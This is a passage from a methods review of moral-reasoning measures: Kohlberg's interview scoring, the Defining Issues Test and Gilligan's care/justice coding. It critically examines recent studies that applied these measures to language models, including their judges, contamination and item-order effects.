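The 1987 manual has 17 steps, which Elm and Weber divide into three parts. In steps 1 to 6, the rater splits the interview into separate judgments, each giving a reason for doing something. In steps 7 to 14, the rater compares these with the manual's "criterion judgments", which are standard answers that are each assigned to a stage. In steps 15 to 17, the rater combines the matches into a stage score for the person.

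To find the right criterion judgment, the rater gives each statement two tags, a norm and an element. The norm is the value the statement is about. Colby and Kohlberg list 12 norms, including life, property, truth, affiliation, law, contract and conscience. The element is the kind of reason that makes the norm matter. There are 17 elements, such as having a duty, avoiding punishment, and good or bad consequences for a group.

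Suppose someone says, "He should steal it. What kind of husband lets his wife die over money?" The rater puts this on the "life" side, since it supports saving the wife over upholding the law. The norm is affiliation, because the statement is about a marriage. The element is upholding character, because the speaker asks what kind of person Heinz would be. The rater then looks for a criterion judgment with the same tags and similar reasoning. The speaker measures Heinz against what people expect of a husband, so the match should be at Stage 3. If the rater finds no match, the statement doesn't count towards the score.

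This example is invented and rather tidy. In a real interview, the same person might also say that shops couldn't survive if everyone took what they needed, which belongs on the "law" side and sounds more like Stage 4. The final score combines matches from both sides and gives more weight to reasons for the option the person chose.

The tags help the rater find a match but don't determine the stage. Dawson (2001) explains in *Layers of Structure* that Kohlberg intended the stage to reflect the structure of an argument, such as whose perspectives it considers, regardless of which value it mentions. But the criterion judgments are worded in terms of what the original interviewees said, and there are 219 of them for just two dilemmas (Heinz, and one about a boy called Joe). Experienced raters learn to "look through" the wording to the structure, but a beginner with the same manual might not.

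Kohlberg and his colleagues also built the manual partly from their own earlier scoring. They took seven sets of interviews, each covering six rounds of testing at four-year intervals, and after long discussion gave every interview an overall stage, using criteria from a previous version of the system. Individual answers from those interviews became the examples in the new manual. This is a sensible way to refine categories, but agreement with the manual is therefore partly agreement with its makers' earlier opinions. The manual may also omit good reasons that those interviewees never gave. According to Snarey and Samuelson, researchers who interviewed people in non-Western cultures found genuine ethical principles that are not in the manual.

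### Four orientations that resemble theory labels

Colby and Kohlberg grouped the 17 elements into four moral orientations. These orientations are the part of their system closest to today's theory labels, although the matches in the table's last column are only approximate.

| Orientation | Elements | Nearest theory label |
|---|---|---|
| Normative order | Obeying authorities, blaming, retribution, rights, duties | Deontological |
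| Consequences | Reputation, reward and punishment, good or harm to individuals and groups | Utilitarian, apart from the self-interested elements |
| Ideals and harmony | Character, self-respect, social harmony, human dignity and autonomy | Virtue-based |
| Fairness | Seeing others' perspectives, reciprocity, equity, social contract | None of the usual four |

The fit is poor in several places. Normative order puts doing one's duty together with obeying whoever is in charge, a pairing Kant would have rejected. Respect for human dignity, the most Kantian idea on the list, is grouped with character and self-respect. Care has no row of its own, and Carol Gilligan objected to Kohlberg's whole approach partly because of this absence.

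Even so, tagging each statement separately would help with the doctor's answer from the first section. The promise of confidentiality (point 1) is a contract norm with the element of duty. The harm to the partner (point 3) is a life norm with the element of consequences for an individual. The caring doctor (point 4) could be an affiliation norm with the element of upholding character. One rater called the whole answer deontological and the other called it utilitarian, but they could agree on all three tags.

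The raters would still disagree about point 2, the loss of trust in doctors. One would combine it with point 1 into a single judgment, in which the promise matters because of its effects on a group. The other would score two judgments, a duty and a consequence. So they disagree in steps 1 to 6, while dividing up the text, before they look at any criterion judgments. A Kohlberg interviewer could have asked a follow-up question about it, but a researcher labelling a model's finished answer usually can't.

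### How well the raters agreed

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published reliability figures for the new method in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), and the 1987 volumes repeat them. They interviewed 43 people aged 8 to 28 twice, three to six weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated in the high 0.90s. Several raters scored 20 of the interviews. The scores from two of the raters correlated at 0.98, and each pair of raters agreed to within a third of a stage 88% to 100% of the time.

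A third of a stage is one step on the finest scale they used. That scale has 13 points, made up of the five stages and two intermediate scores between each stage and the next. Raters gave the same score on it only a little more than half the time. On a coarser scale, with one intermediate score between stages, exact agreement was at least 75%. These are still good results for open-ended text, and Elm and Weber judged the method well within the accepted limits for reliability.

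But a tolerance lets raters agree more easily, sometimes without any skill. A rater who never read the interviews and scored everyone halfway between Stages 3 and 4 would be within half a stage of everyone who belonged from Stage 3 to Stage 4, which includes many adults. The wide range of ages also raises the correlation, because almost anyone can tell an eight-year-old's reasoning from a graduate student's. And the correlation can be high even if one rater always scores higher than the other, as long as both put people in the same order.

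This kind of tolerance makes sense for stages because they are ordered, so a rater who says 3 when another says 4 has nearly agreed. It can't be used for theory labels such as "care-based" and "deontological", which have no order. The 1983 figures are also only for stage scores, not for norms, elements or orientations, so they are not evidence that raters could reliably tell a duty from a consequence.

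Raters can even agree on a score for different reasons. Dawson had eight expert raters think aloud as they scored passages from interviews. Two used Kohlberg's method and a related one for people's ideas of a good life. The other six used a method that ignores moral content and scores only how abstract the concepts are and how the argument is organized logically. The two groups' average scores were within one full level of each other 97.6% of the time, but the raters' criteria varied widely. Some looked for particular ideas, some for the speaker's social perspective, and some for logical form.

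In a larger comparison of 637 interviews scored by both methods, the scores were within half a level of each other 84% to 89% of the time at the higher levels, but only 50% to 61% of the time at the lower ones. A separate analysis of 378 interviews found a correlation of 0.92 after adjusting for measurement error. Dawson concludes that the methods mostly measure the same thing, the complexity of the reasoning. If so, a high stage score may reflect someone's morals less than their ability to build intricate arguments, which language models do very well.

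### The critics and the revised manual

William Kurtines and Esther Greif published the best-known early criticism of the interview in *The Development of Moral Thought* (1974). They complained that researchers varied which dilemmas they used and how many, that scoring was complicated and left too much to the rater's judgment, and that Kohlberg's group had published hardly any evidence of reliability. They also doubted that the stages predicted behaviour or came in a fixed order. Anthony Cortese's objections to the scoring in 1984 included poor standardization and researcher bias.

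The usual reply is that the later manual solved these problems. Elm and Weber describe it as the third generation of Kohlberg's scoring system, with clearer distinctions between stages and many more examples of each, and they say these improvements have minimized wide variations in scoring due to bias. This is a mostly fair answer to Kurtines and Greif, because they wrote before the new method existed and the 1983 study supplied the reliability figures they had asked for. It is a less convincing answer to Cortese. His paper, *Standard Issue Scoring of Moral Reasoning*, is named after the new method, so only changes made after the version he examined can count as a reply. And although extra examples help raters agree, they don't prove that the stages are real.

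Another drawback of improving a manual is that scores from different editions may not be comparable. In *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, Rupp (1996) interviewed 70 high school students, half of them girls, and scored the transcripts with the 1979 edition of the manual without knowing the students' sex. Several years later, Rupp scored the same transcripts again with the 1987 edition. The scored level of moral reasoning changed for 48% of the students (40% of the girls and 57% of the boys), and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73. The biggest changes were around Stage 3 and the transition from Stage 2.

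The transcripts had not changed, so nearly half of these teenagers' scores changed for reasons unrelated to their reasoning. The new edition of the manual had more criterion judgments, which may have changed the scores, but Rupp may also have become stricter, more practised or out of practice in the years between scorings. The study can't separate these effects. Rescoring some of the transcripts with the 1979 edition at the later date would have done so. Anyone who revises a codebook halfway through a study of language models faces the same problem, and can address it in the same way with little extra work.

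Rupp also compared the elements that boys and girls used and found differences only within normative order, where boys appealed to blame more often. This is one of the few results about the orientations themselves, and it comes from a single rater.

### Does a person have a stage?

A stage score is meant to be a disposition claim in the sense of the previous section. Kohlberg believed that each stage is a "structured whole", so that someone at Stage 4 would use Stage 4 reasoning on most problems, except during periods of transition. Snarey and Samuelson consider both this claim and the fixed order of the stages well supported by research.

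Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton disagree in *Toward a More Pragmatic Approach to Morality* (2005), which reviews studies, many of them their own, where the same people reasoned at different stages about different dilemmas. People tended to use lower stages for drink-driving or a business deal than for the Heinz dilemma. Krebs and Denton infer that adults keep earlier ways of reasoning available and use whichever suits the situation, including their own interests in it. In their view, people reason at their best about Heinz because they have nothing at stake.

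The two views are closer than they sound. Elm and Weber, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, accept that a Stage 4 reasoner can still assess a situation from Stage 2 or 3, and warn of "story pull", where familiarity with a scenario changes the level of the answer. Dawson reports that people with average scores at Stages 3 to 5 typically received scores spanning 0.60 to 0.85 of a stage. A range that wide makes it hard to choose between Stages 3 and 4, though not to tell whether someone is nearer Stage 2 or 5. But those scores came from standard interviews, so they aren't evidence against Krebs and Denton's point about everyday life.

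Kohlberg's group also tried a label based on content instead of structure. According to Snarey and Samuelson, the group used nine criteria drawn from Piaget and Kant to divide people into Type A and Type B. Type B reasoners treat persons as ends in themselves, see duties as real obligations, and don't rely on authority or tradition to justify a judgment. Either type can occur at any stage. The rater considers each dilemma as a whole and needs evidence from two of the three dilemmas to assign Type B.

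This label seemed to predict behaviour. Kohlberg had interviews from 26 students who had taken part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, where an experimenter told them to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. None of the Type A students quit the experiment, while 18% of those with an ambiguous type and 86% of the Type B students did, regardless of their stage. Each percentage is based on only a handful of students. But theory labels for language models need this sort of test, because refusing an order in a laboratory is very different from talking about autonomy in an interview.

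### Stage scores for language models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses. It placed 86% at the postconventional stages (55% at Stage 5 and 31% at Stage 6) and only 10% at Stage 4. The researchers say about half of human responses are at Stage 4.

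The human baseline needs a better source. Kasat and colleagues cite the moral development literature in general and the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. That survey did not measure Kohlberg's stages. The claim that most adults reason at the conventional level is common in the literature on Kohlberg, so models probably do differ from most adults, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

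The scoring also differed from Kohlberg's. The judge assigned a stage to each response as a whole, as raters did before the manual existed, instead of breaking the response into statements and matching each with a criterion judgment. It placed nearly a third of the responses at Stage 6, although Elm and Weber note that later versions of the manual no longer score Stage 6 and that researchers usually merge it with Stage 5.

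Merging the two stages would not change the 86% figure, but it would remove most of the differences between models. Their average scores range from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the largest Qwen model, so the ranking depends heavily on how the judge separated Stage 5 from Stage 6. Kohlberg's own group had stopped trying to score that distinction, but Kasat and colleagues' finding that larger models scored slightly higher also depends on it. Size explained about 5% of the variation in scores.

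To check the judge, Kasat and colleagues compared GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges. Their average scores were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, which the researchers describe as high agreement. But averages can match even when judges score individual responses differently. If one judge gives two responses a 5 and a 6, and another gives them a 6 and a 5, their averages are identical even though they disagree on both responses. The researchers needed to report how often the judges assigned the same stage to the same response.

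The percentages for the six stages imply an average score of about 5.12, but the 13 models' averages have a mean of 5.38, and all three judges averaged at least 5.35. The percentages and the averages may come from different subsets of the responses.

The main evidence that the models were consistent across dilemmas is an intraclass correlation above 0.90. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the models. Kasat and colleagues take the high value to mean that models answer the same way whatever the problem, but the version they used excludes differences in difficulty between dilemmas. It could equal 1 even if every model scored two stages lower on the stolen-food dilemma than on the others.

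The narrow range of scores makes the intraclass correlation of 0.90 even harder to interpret. The models' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.26 of a stage. For models this similar to produce such a high correlation, a model's score on one dilemma could typically differ by only about 0.09 of a stage from the score predicted by its own average and the dilemma's difficulty. But the published averages look like means of 18 whole-number scores per model, one for each combination of dilemma and prompt. If so, a model's score on a single dilemma is the mean of three whole numbers and can change only in steps of a third of a stage, which is hard to reconcile with typical differences of 0.09.

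A simpler figure, the average score for each dilemma, supports the researchers better. It ranged only from 5.28 (stolen food) to 5.61 (the trolley), and people would probably vary more if Krebs and Denton are right. But Kohlberg expected a person who was really at a stage to reason at that stage across many dilemmas. The researchers therefore need a further argument for treating consistency as evidence against a genuine stage in models when it is evidence for one in people.

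Kasat and colleagues argue that alignment training taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They anticipate the objection that the judges, which had similar training, might score the same language too highly. They reply that a judge that inflated every score could not produce such consistency across dilemmas, and that three judges from different companies agreed. They add that some models gave reasons that didn't fit the action they chose, and that inflation should affect this finding less because it comes from a comparison within a single response.

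The consistency argument seems backwards to me, since a judge that gives any fluent answer a 5 or a 6 would produce the same lack of variation.

The agreement between judges was calculated from averages. The researchers also report a mismatch between models' reasons and actions, which they call "moral decoupling". They found it mainly in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices "more consistent with" Stage 3 or 4. But Kohlberg's manual doesn't assign stages to choices. It has criterion judgments both for stealing the drug and for not stealing it, and it separates the stages by the reasons given. Without a rule for assigning stages to actions, a mismatch may only mean that the judge expected a different choice.

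The researchers also point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control because it should have had less training in moral talk. They say that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower on moral stage than comparable general-purpose models. The vocabulary finding may well hold, but the model's average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

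Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they lack causal evidence. They also acknowledge that the top stages closely resemble what alignment training rewards, which may make their reading circular, and they recommend checking the judge against human raters. One of their secondary results fits Dawson's view of what stage scores measure. Models with denser and more syntactically complex prose got higher stages (correlations of 0.61 and 0.55), so the judge may have been scoring how elaborate the writing was. A set of such text measures explained 68% of the variation in the models' average stages, compared with 27% for size alone.

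Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) asked 14 models to play a teacher in 88 school dilemmas, in English and in Chinese. Nine experts in education and ethics placed each answer at one of Kohlberg's three levels, and the majority rating was final. The experts' agreement was high (multi-rater kappa = 0.799), though three levels are easier to agree on than six stages.

These experts rated DeepSeek's models as conventional in English but close to postconventional in Chinese. On a scale where 2 is conventional and 3 is postconventional, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.97 and 2.92. Kasat and colleagues' judge, using a different scale, had given DeepSeek-R1 an average of 5.33, well inside the postconventional range. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between languages to the cultural norms in the models' training data. The experts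 may also have read the two languages differently, since the overall agreement figure wouldn't reveal a shift that all nine raters shared. Either way, whether DeepSeek-R1 was rated conventional or postconventional depended on the language it was tested in.

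## Replacing the coder with fixed items: the Defining Issues Test

James Rest, a psychologist who built on Kohlberg's theory, avoided disagreement between raters by replacing them with fixed items. In 1974, he and his colleagues published the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in which people read a dilemma and mark how much each of 12 items matters to the decision. They had keyed most items to one of Kohlberg's stages in advance, so scoring takes only arithmetic. Rest, Thoma and colleagues recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* (1997) that Kohlberg supported the project but compared it to alchemy, because a multiple-choice test that could measure moral judgment seemed too good to be true.

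### From rankings to a score

The original test has six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug. A second version, the DIT2, has five newer ones, and *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) prints one of them. During a famine in northern India, Mustaq Singh considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. Respondents say whether they favour taking the food, rate the importance of 12 questions, and rank the four most important. The questions include "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?", whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, and whether stealing would do more total good for everyone.

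The questions are deliberately short and cryptic. Respondents have to fill in the rest of the argument using ways of thinking they already have, and should pass over a question that seems simplistic or makes no sense to them.

The standard score is the P score (for "principled"), which counts only items from Stages 5 and 6. Such an item earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, so each story is worth 10 points and the original six-story test is worth 60. The score doesn't depend on whether the respondent thinks Heinz should steal the drug. Suppose someone ranks Stage 5 or 6 items first and third for Heinz, which earns 6 points, then earns 4, 7, 3, 5 and 2 on the other stories. The total is 27 out of 60, or 45%, so the P score is 45.

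The P score ignores the ratings and all the lower-stage items. In a study of dental students, Rest's group noticed that ethics teaching led students to rank principled items higher and also to reject items from Stages 2 and 3 more firmly. The group's N2 index, which it uses for the DIT2, captures both effects:

1. Subtract the person's average importance rating for Stage 2 and 3 items from their average for Stage 5 and 6 items.
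2. Divide the result by the standard deviation of that person's ratings of all these items.
3. Multiply by three, so that the ratings and the rankings have about equal influence, and add the P score.
4. Rescale the total so that N2 has the same average and spread as P in a reference sample.

Two people with a P score of 45 can therefore have different N2 scores. The one who rates self-interested items almost as highly as principled ones gets the lower score.

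Rest and colleagues tried dozens of indexes and kept N2, the one that best produced the results they expected, such as higher scores after ethics courses. N2's success on the studies used to choose it is therefore less impressive. The 1999 study is a fairer test because it used 200 new people. Under the new scoring, the correlation with education level was 0.69 for the DIT2 and 0.68 for the original test, compared with 0.62 under the old scoring. The researchers suspect that part of the gain came from discarding fewer of the youngest students.

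The test's scoring rules exclude people whose answers look careless or insincere. A few items sound impressive but mean nothing, apparently including "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Ranking one of these items first, second, third or fourth adds the same 4, 3, 2 or 1 points, and the DIT2 rules exclude anyone with more than 10. A person could therefore rank a meaningless item first in two stories but not in three. Other checks cover missing answers and ratings that contradict the rankings. The researchers set the limits by trial and error, using fake answer sheets, some with the marks arranged in the shape of Christmas trees. The new checks excluded 8 of the 200 people, while the old ones had excluded 46, including 58% of the ninth graders.

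### Reliability without raters

Two scorers with the same answer sheet will always calculate the same P score, so reliability depends on whether the respondent is consistent. One measure of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one story also score high on the others. In the 1999 study, alpha was 0.76 for the P score on the original test (154 people) and 0.81 for N2 on the DIT2 (192 people). In two earlier samples, each of more than 900 people, alpha was 0.78 and 0.76 for P, and 0.83 and 0.80 for N2. With only three stories, alpha for the P score fell to about 0.64, so a score from one or two dilemmas is unreliable.

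Rest and colleagues say that test-retest reliability is "about the same" as alpha, but they don't describe the samples. Scores on the two versions of the test correlated at 0.79 in 178 people when both were scored with N2.

*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) and the 1999 paper both report a significant correlation between the Defining Issues Test and Kohlberg's interview, but neither gives its size. A significant correlation can be small, and a wide range of ages in the sample could inflate even a large one, as with the interview's own reliability figures.

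### Recognizing a reason and producing one

Recognizing a good reason is easier than thinking of one. Elm and Weber note that people often show Stage 5 and 6 reasoning on the DIT but rarely in interviews, and they warn against comparing P scores with interview stages.

Rest and colleagues see this as an advantage of the DIT. They argue that people know more than they can put into words, just as a three-year-old can follow grammatical rules without being able to state them. They also distrust interviews because the answers tend to match the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, Carol Gilligan's sounded like feminists, and those in a third project said they didn't deliberate at all. People may explain their judgments by repeating what they think psychologists believe. This is also a good reason to distrust a language model's explanations of its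 moral judgments, since its training data probably include all these theories. But a respondent who has learned which reasons psychologists admire could also pick them out of the DIT's list.

Fixed items also leave it to the test's author, rather than a rater, to decide which theory an answer reflects. Suppose the author turned the doctor's case from the first section into a test with the item "Would patients stop trusting doctors who break promises?" The author would have to settle the two raters' disagreement by classifying the item as either utilitarian or deontological, and everyone who ranked it first would get that label. Respondents could still choose it for either kind of reason, but their rankings wouldn't show which.

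Large samples allow some checks on the key. Rest's group found that people treated Stage 2 and Stage 3 items as a single kind, so it replaced the stages with three "schemas": personal interest (Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and postconventional (Stages 5 and 6). Another check supported the test designers' original judgment. Jean Evens weighted items by how people had responded on more than 58,000 answer sheets, and every index she built this way did worse than the P score.

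Even with both checks, the P score does not identify which ethical theory a respondent uses. The postconventional schema, like Kohlberg's Stage 5, covers several theories. Rest and colleagues deliberately defined it to include utilitarian, social contract, virtue-based and feminist ideals, provided that people can share and debate them.

### Verbal ability and politics

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, concluded that the DIT is "simply another way of measuring verbal ability". They based this on finding no significant relationship between DIT scores and personality measures, especially after controlling for verbal ability.

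Rest and colleagues replied in 1997 that they had never claimed a link with personality, and that Rest's 1979 book had already cited six studies controlling for verbal or general ability. In one of these, with 73 people, DIT scores still correlated at 0.36 with libertarian political attitudes after the researchers controlled for an ability test. This is good evidence against the claim that the DIT measures only verbal ability, but verbal ability could still account for much of the score. One of the highest correlations that Rest's group reports (0.67, in 140 people) is with a test of moral comprehension, in which people read an argument and choose the sentence that best summarizes it. Language models are very good at reading tasks like this.

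Emler, Renwick and Malone raised a different objection in 1983, about the correlation with political attitudes. They argued that moral reasoning and political attitude are "by and large one and the same thing". On their view, adults who prefer Stage 5 items to Stage 4 items are more liberal rather than more developed.

Rest and colleagues tested this in their 1999 study by also measuring people's religious fundamentalism, their position on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and their views on issues such as free speech and abortion. N2 correlated at 0.50 with support for civil liberties, and at 0.51 after they controlled for religion and political position. Rest and colleagues also argue that postconventional thinkers exist across the political spectrum, including the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick.

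Controlling for politics statistically is a weaker reply than it looks, because one five-point question measures someone's politics crudely and leaves a lot of politics in the scores. The outcome is also a set of political opinions. If Emler and colleagues are right that the DIT is in effect a long test of political outlook, it should predict those opinions better than one question does. Evidence about behaviour would be more convincing. In one review, DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision-making, though this count doesn't show how strong the relationships were.

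### Scores for language models

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested seven models on five of the original dilemmas and four new ones. They left out a dilemma about giving a dying patient an overdose because most models wouldn't answer it. GPT-4 had a P score of 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 they give for graduate students. GPT-3 scored 29.84, about the same as the 30.56 expected from ranking the items at random. Most of the others scored like college students or average adults. Scores also depend on the choice of dilemmas; GPT-4's rose to 58.81 without the one about an escaped prisoner.

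In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the DIT2 to four chatbots ten times each in August 2025. The table compares the chatbots' average scores with those from Rest and colleagues' 1999 study. The P scores for people come from the original DIT, and all other scores come from the DIT2.

| | P score | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth graders | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| College freshmen | 28.7 | 30.6 |
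| College seniors | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four chatbots scored above the average for the most educated group, who were mostly dental students. Han and Chua also conclude that Claude 4.1 reasons at a lower level than its predecessor, but their P scores differ by only 5.4 points. Each first-place ranking on the DIT2 is worth 8 points, so a single different first choice across the five stories could produce a larger gap.

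Their finding that Claude 4 was the most consistent chatbot also needs checking. Schema scores are percentages of the 50 ranking points in a complete DIT2 run, so each score should be an even number. No ten even numbers have the average (20.6) and standard deviation (1.14) reported for Claude 4's personal interest score. Some runs may have been incomplete, or the researchers may have calculated the scores differently.

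Results for DeepSeek-R1 are very different. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports scores of 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, and interprets them as a sign of reasoning between self-preservation and social convention. But ranking the items at random would produce similar scores on Tanmay and colleagues' dilemmas. R1's open answers scored much higher in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. Its answers to school dilemmas scored higher in Chinese than in English, the reverse of its DIT result.

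People usually seem more advanced when they recognize reasons than when they produce them, but R1 seems more advanced when it writes. The studies used different dilemmas, so the format may not be the only cause. The result is still what we would expect if R1 writes fluent moral prose without using the same standards to rank reasons.

### When the model may know the test

A model's training data could include the dilemmas, the items or the scoring key. Tanmay and colleagues had to buy the original test, but the Heinz dilemma is famous and the 1999 paper includes the famine story with all 12 items. They wrote their four new dilemmas partly to avoid this problem, but then published them, so the training data of later models may include those too.

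They don't give separate averages for the old and new dilemmas, which would have been the obvious check. The results they do give suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because most models did well on one old dilemma and one new one, and all did badly on two of the old ones.

A model that has learned Kohlberg's theory can probably tell which items belong to Stages 5 and 6, even if it hasn't memorized the key. According to Elm and Weber, the meaningless items prevent people from faking a higher score, but they catch only respondents who choose items because they sound impressive. In Han and Chua's results, each chatbot's average scores for the three schemas add up to exactly 100. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, no chatbot ever put a meaningless item in its top four. The check therefore can't separate a model that cares about principles from one that knows which items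 raise the score. Researchers could ask the model, in a separate conversation, to assign each item to a stage. If it does so correctly, a high P score is weak evidence of what it would treat as important elsewhere.

The order of the items can also affect the score. GPT-3 often chose the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. Tanmay and colleagues caught this because they used 48 versions of each dilemma, combining eight orders of the items with all six orders of the possible verdicts. With a single fixed order, GPT-3's score would have depended on which items were in those positions, and repeating that order ten times would have made the result look stable. Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run, so their study can't rule out a similar effect.

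Averaging over many orders removes the advantage of a lucky position but makes middling scores ambiguous. Suppose a model chooses by content half the time and by position the other half. If choosing only by content would give a P score of 60 and choosing only by position about 30, the model will average about 45, like a typical college student, even though students need not reason that way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes that models' DIT results get substantially worse when the language or prompt varies, and considers this a sign that models match the form of good answers instead of reasoning from principles. The range of scores across orders is therefore as important as the average.

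### When to use fixed items

Fixed items work well for comparing many models, languages or prompts, because scoring takes little work and is identical every time. They also suit a model that has to weigh other people's reasons, such as one that sorts submissions to an ethics committee. For research on people, Elm and Weber similarly suggest using the interview to study executives' speeches and the DIT to study the audience.

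To test a language model, researchers should write new dilemmas, keep the key private and shuffle the items. Several people should key the items independently and report how often they agreed before any discussion. Tanmay and colleagues keyed their new items independently and rewrote any on which they couldn't reach a clear consensus. Researchers should also report each story's score beside the score expected by chance.

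Fixed items are a poor choice for studying the advice the doctor received. The doctor gave the model no list of reasons, so it matters whether the model mentions the danger to the partner on its own, and a list could supply that reason. A researcher who wanted theory labels could assign each item to a theory instead of a stage, but would first have to settle disputes like the one about trust in doctors.

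## Coding care against justice

Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scoring ranked moral reasons about relationships below other kinds. In *In a Different Voice*, Gilligan (1985) writes that theories of development describe an arc from dependence to autonomy, in which people separate from others and learn to think independently of context. Someone who keeps asking what a particular friend needs looks immature on that scale. She thought women give more reasons about relationships, which tend to match Kohlberg's Stage 3, and so get lower scores than they deserve.

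The predicted sex difference in scores mostly did not appear. Lawrence Walker reviewed 61 studies that used Kohlberg's model and found no general difference between the sexes. Where men scored higher, they were also better educated, according to *From ethics of care to psychology of care*.

Gilligan's complaint about what the scoring leaves out has more support. Wark (1996) reports in *Real-Life Moral Judgment* that only 12% of the 708 criterion judgments in Kohlberg's manual are care-based. When Wark asked students what was at stake in everyday dilemmas, 44% of the issues they listed were care-based. The comparison is a little unfair to Kohlberg, because the students could list issues they didn't consider moral.

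Gilligan also claimed more broadly that each person has a moral orientation, a tendency to see moral problems as matters of either care or justice. Gilligan (1987), in *Moral orientation and moral development*, compares this to seeing a drawing as either a young woman or an old one. People can learn to see both, but often still find one more compelling. Testing this claim about people's dispositions required a way to code what they said.

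### From interviews to codes

Nona Lyons published a coding scheme in 1983. Lyons, in *Two Perspectives*, developed it from interviews with children, adolescents and adults. The rater finds each consideration in an interview and gives it one of two codes:

- **Care:** relationships, caring, promoting other people's welfare or preventing harm to them.
- **Justice:** conflicting claims between oneself and others (including society), or impartial rules and standards, especially fairness and reciprocity.

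A person's orientation is whichever code appears more often. Gilligan and Attanucci used this approach in 1988 on moral dilemmas from people's own lives, with a third category for orientations that combined care and justice. Most participants reasoned mainly in one way. Those who favoured care were mostly women, and those who favoured justice were mostly men.

The two codes can overlap, since someone can worry about a friend and about fairness in the same sentence. So Wark (1992), in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-Role, and Type of Moral Dilemma*, scored each judgment from 0 (justice) to 100 (care), with 25, 50 and 75 for mixtures. A typical dilemma produced about seven judgments, and their average was the person's care score. A second rater scored about a quarter of the material. The two raters' averages were within 10 points for 79% of the responses to Kohlberg's dilemmas, but for only 70% or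 71% of the responses about real life.

In the 1996 thesis, the raters agreed on 88% to 100% of the responses, but with a looser tolerance of 12.5 points. For one dilemma, they always agreed within the tolerance, yet their scores correlated at only 0.22. Nearly everyone had reasoned about that dilemma in terms of justice, so the scores had little variation for a correlation to measure. Agreement on averages can also hide disagreement about individual judgments, as it could for the judges in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*.

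The definitions are a bigger problem for labelling by ethical theory. Because Lyons counts preventing harm as care, much of what a utilitarian says would be coded as care. Justice includes the claims of the self, so in the 1996 thesis Wark counted worries about consequences to oneself as justice-based. A student who won't cheat for fear of getting caught therefore gets the same code as one who thinks cheating is unfair.

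Wark's scale can give odd results, as with the doctor's answer. The promise (point 1) would probably score 0, and the harm to the partner (point 3) and the caring doctor (point 4) would each score 100. Point 2, the loss of trust in doctors, could score 100 if it is read as being about a relationship, or 0 if it is read as being about a standard the profession has to uphold. The average would be 75 on the first reading, which the 1992 thesis classes as primarily care, and 50 on the second, which counts as both care and justice. The earlier raters called this answer deontological and utilitarian, but Wark's scale has neither label.

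### Different people, different dilemmas

Gilligan and Attanucci let each participant choose a dilemma, so participants were reasoning about different problems. If women tended to describe a friend in trouble and men cheating, their reasons would differ even if both sexes thought in the same way.

Wark's 1992 study tested this explanation with 110 students, half of them women. The students answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and described two moral conflicts of their own, one that involved them personally and one that did not. On the personal conflicts, women averaged a care score of 69% and men 39%. But women had also reported more conflicts about care. After Wark controlled for the type of conflict, the sex difference disappeared.

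Wark and Dennis Krebs published a study with this design in 1996, apparently based on the same students. They sorted the personal dilemmas into three types: prosocial (helping or loyalty), antisocial (temptation or someone else's wrongdoing), and pressure from friends or parents. Five times as many women as men described a prosocial dilemma, and twice as many men as women described an antisocial one. Both sexes used more care reasoning on prosocial dilemmas, and the gender difference again disappeared once they controlled for dilemma type.

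The study also counts against the idea that people have a stable orientation. Only 8.5% of participants had the same orientation score on all three dilemmas (Kohlberg's, the impersonal one and the personal one). If scores had been spread evenly and at random over the scale's five points, 4% of participants would have had matching scores.

An exact match is a demanding test, though. In the 1992 thesis, 38% of the students who answered all three stayed on the same point or adjacent ones, compared with about 23% expected by chance on the same assumption. Care scores on the two real-life dilemmas also correlated at 0.43, while neither correlated much with scores on Kohlberg's dilemmas (0.07 and 0.08). These results may be a weak sign of a real orientation, or people who chose a relationship problem for one answer may have chosen a similar problem for the other.

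### Gilligan's side

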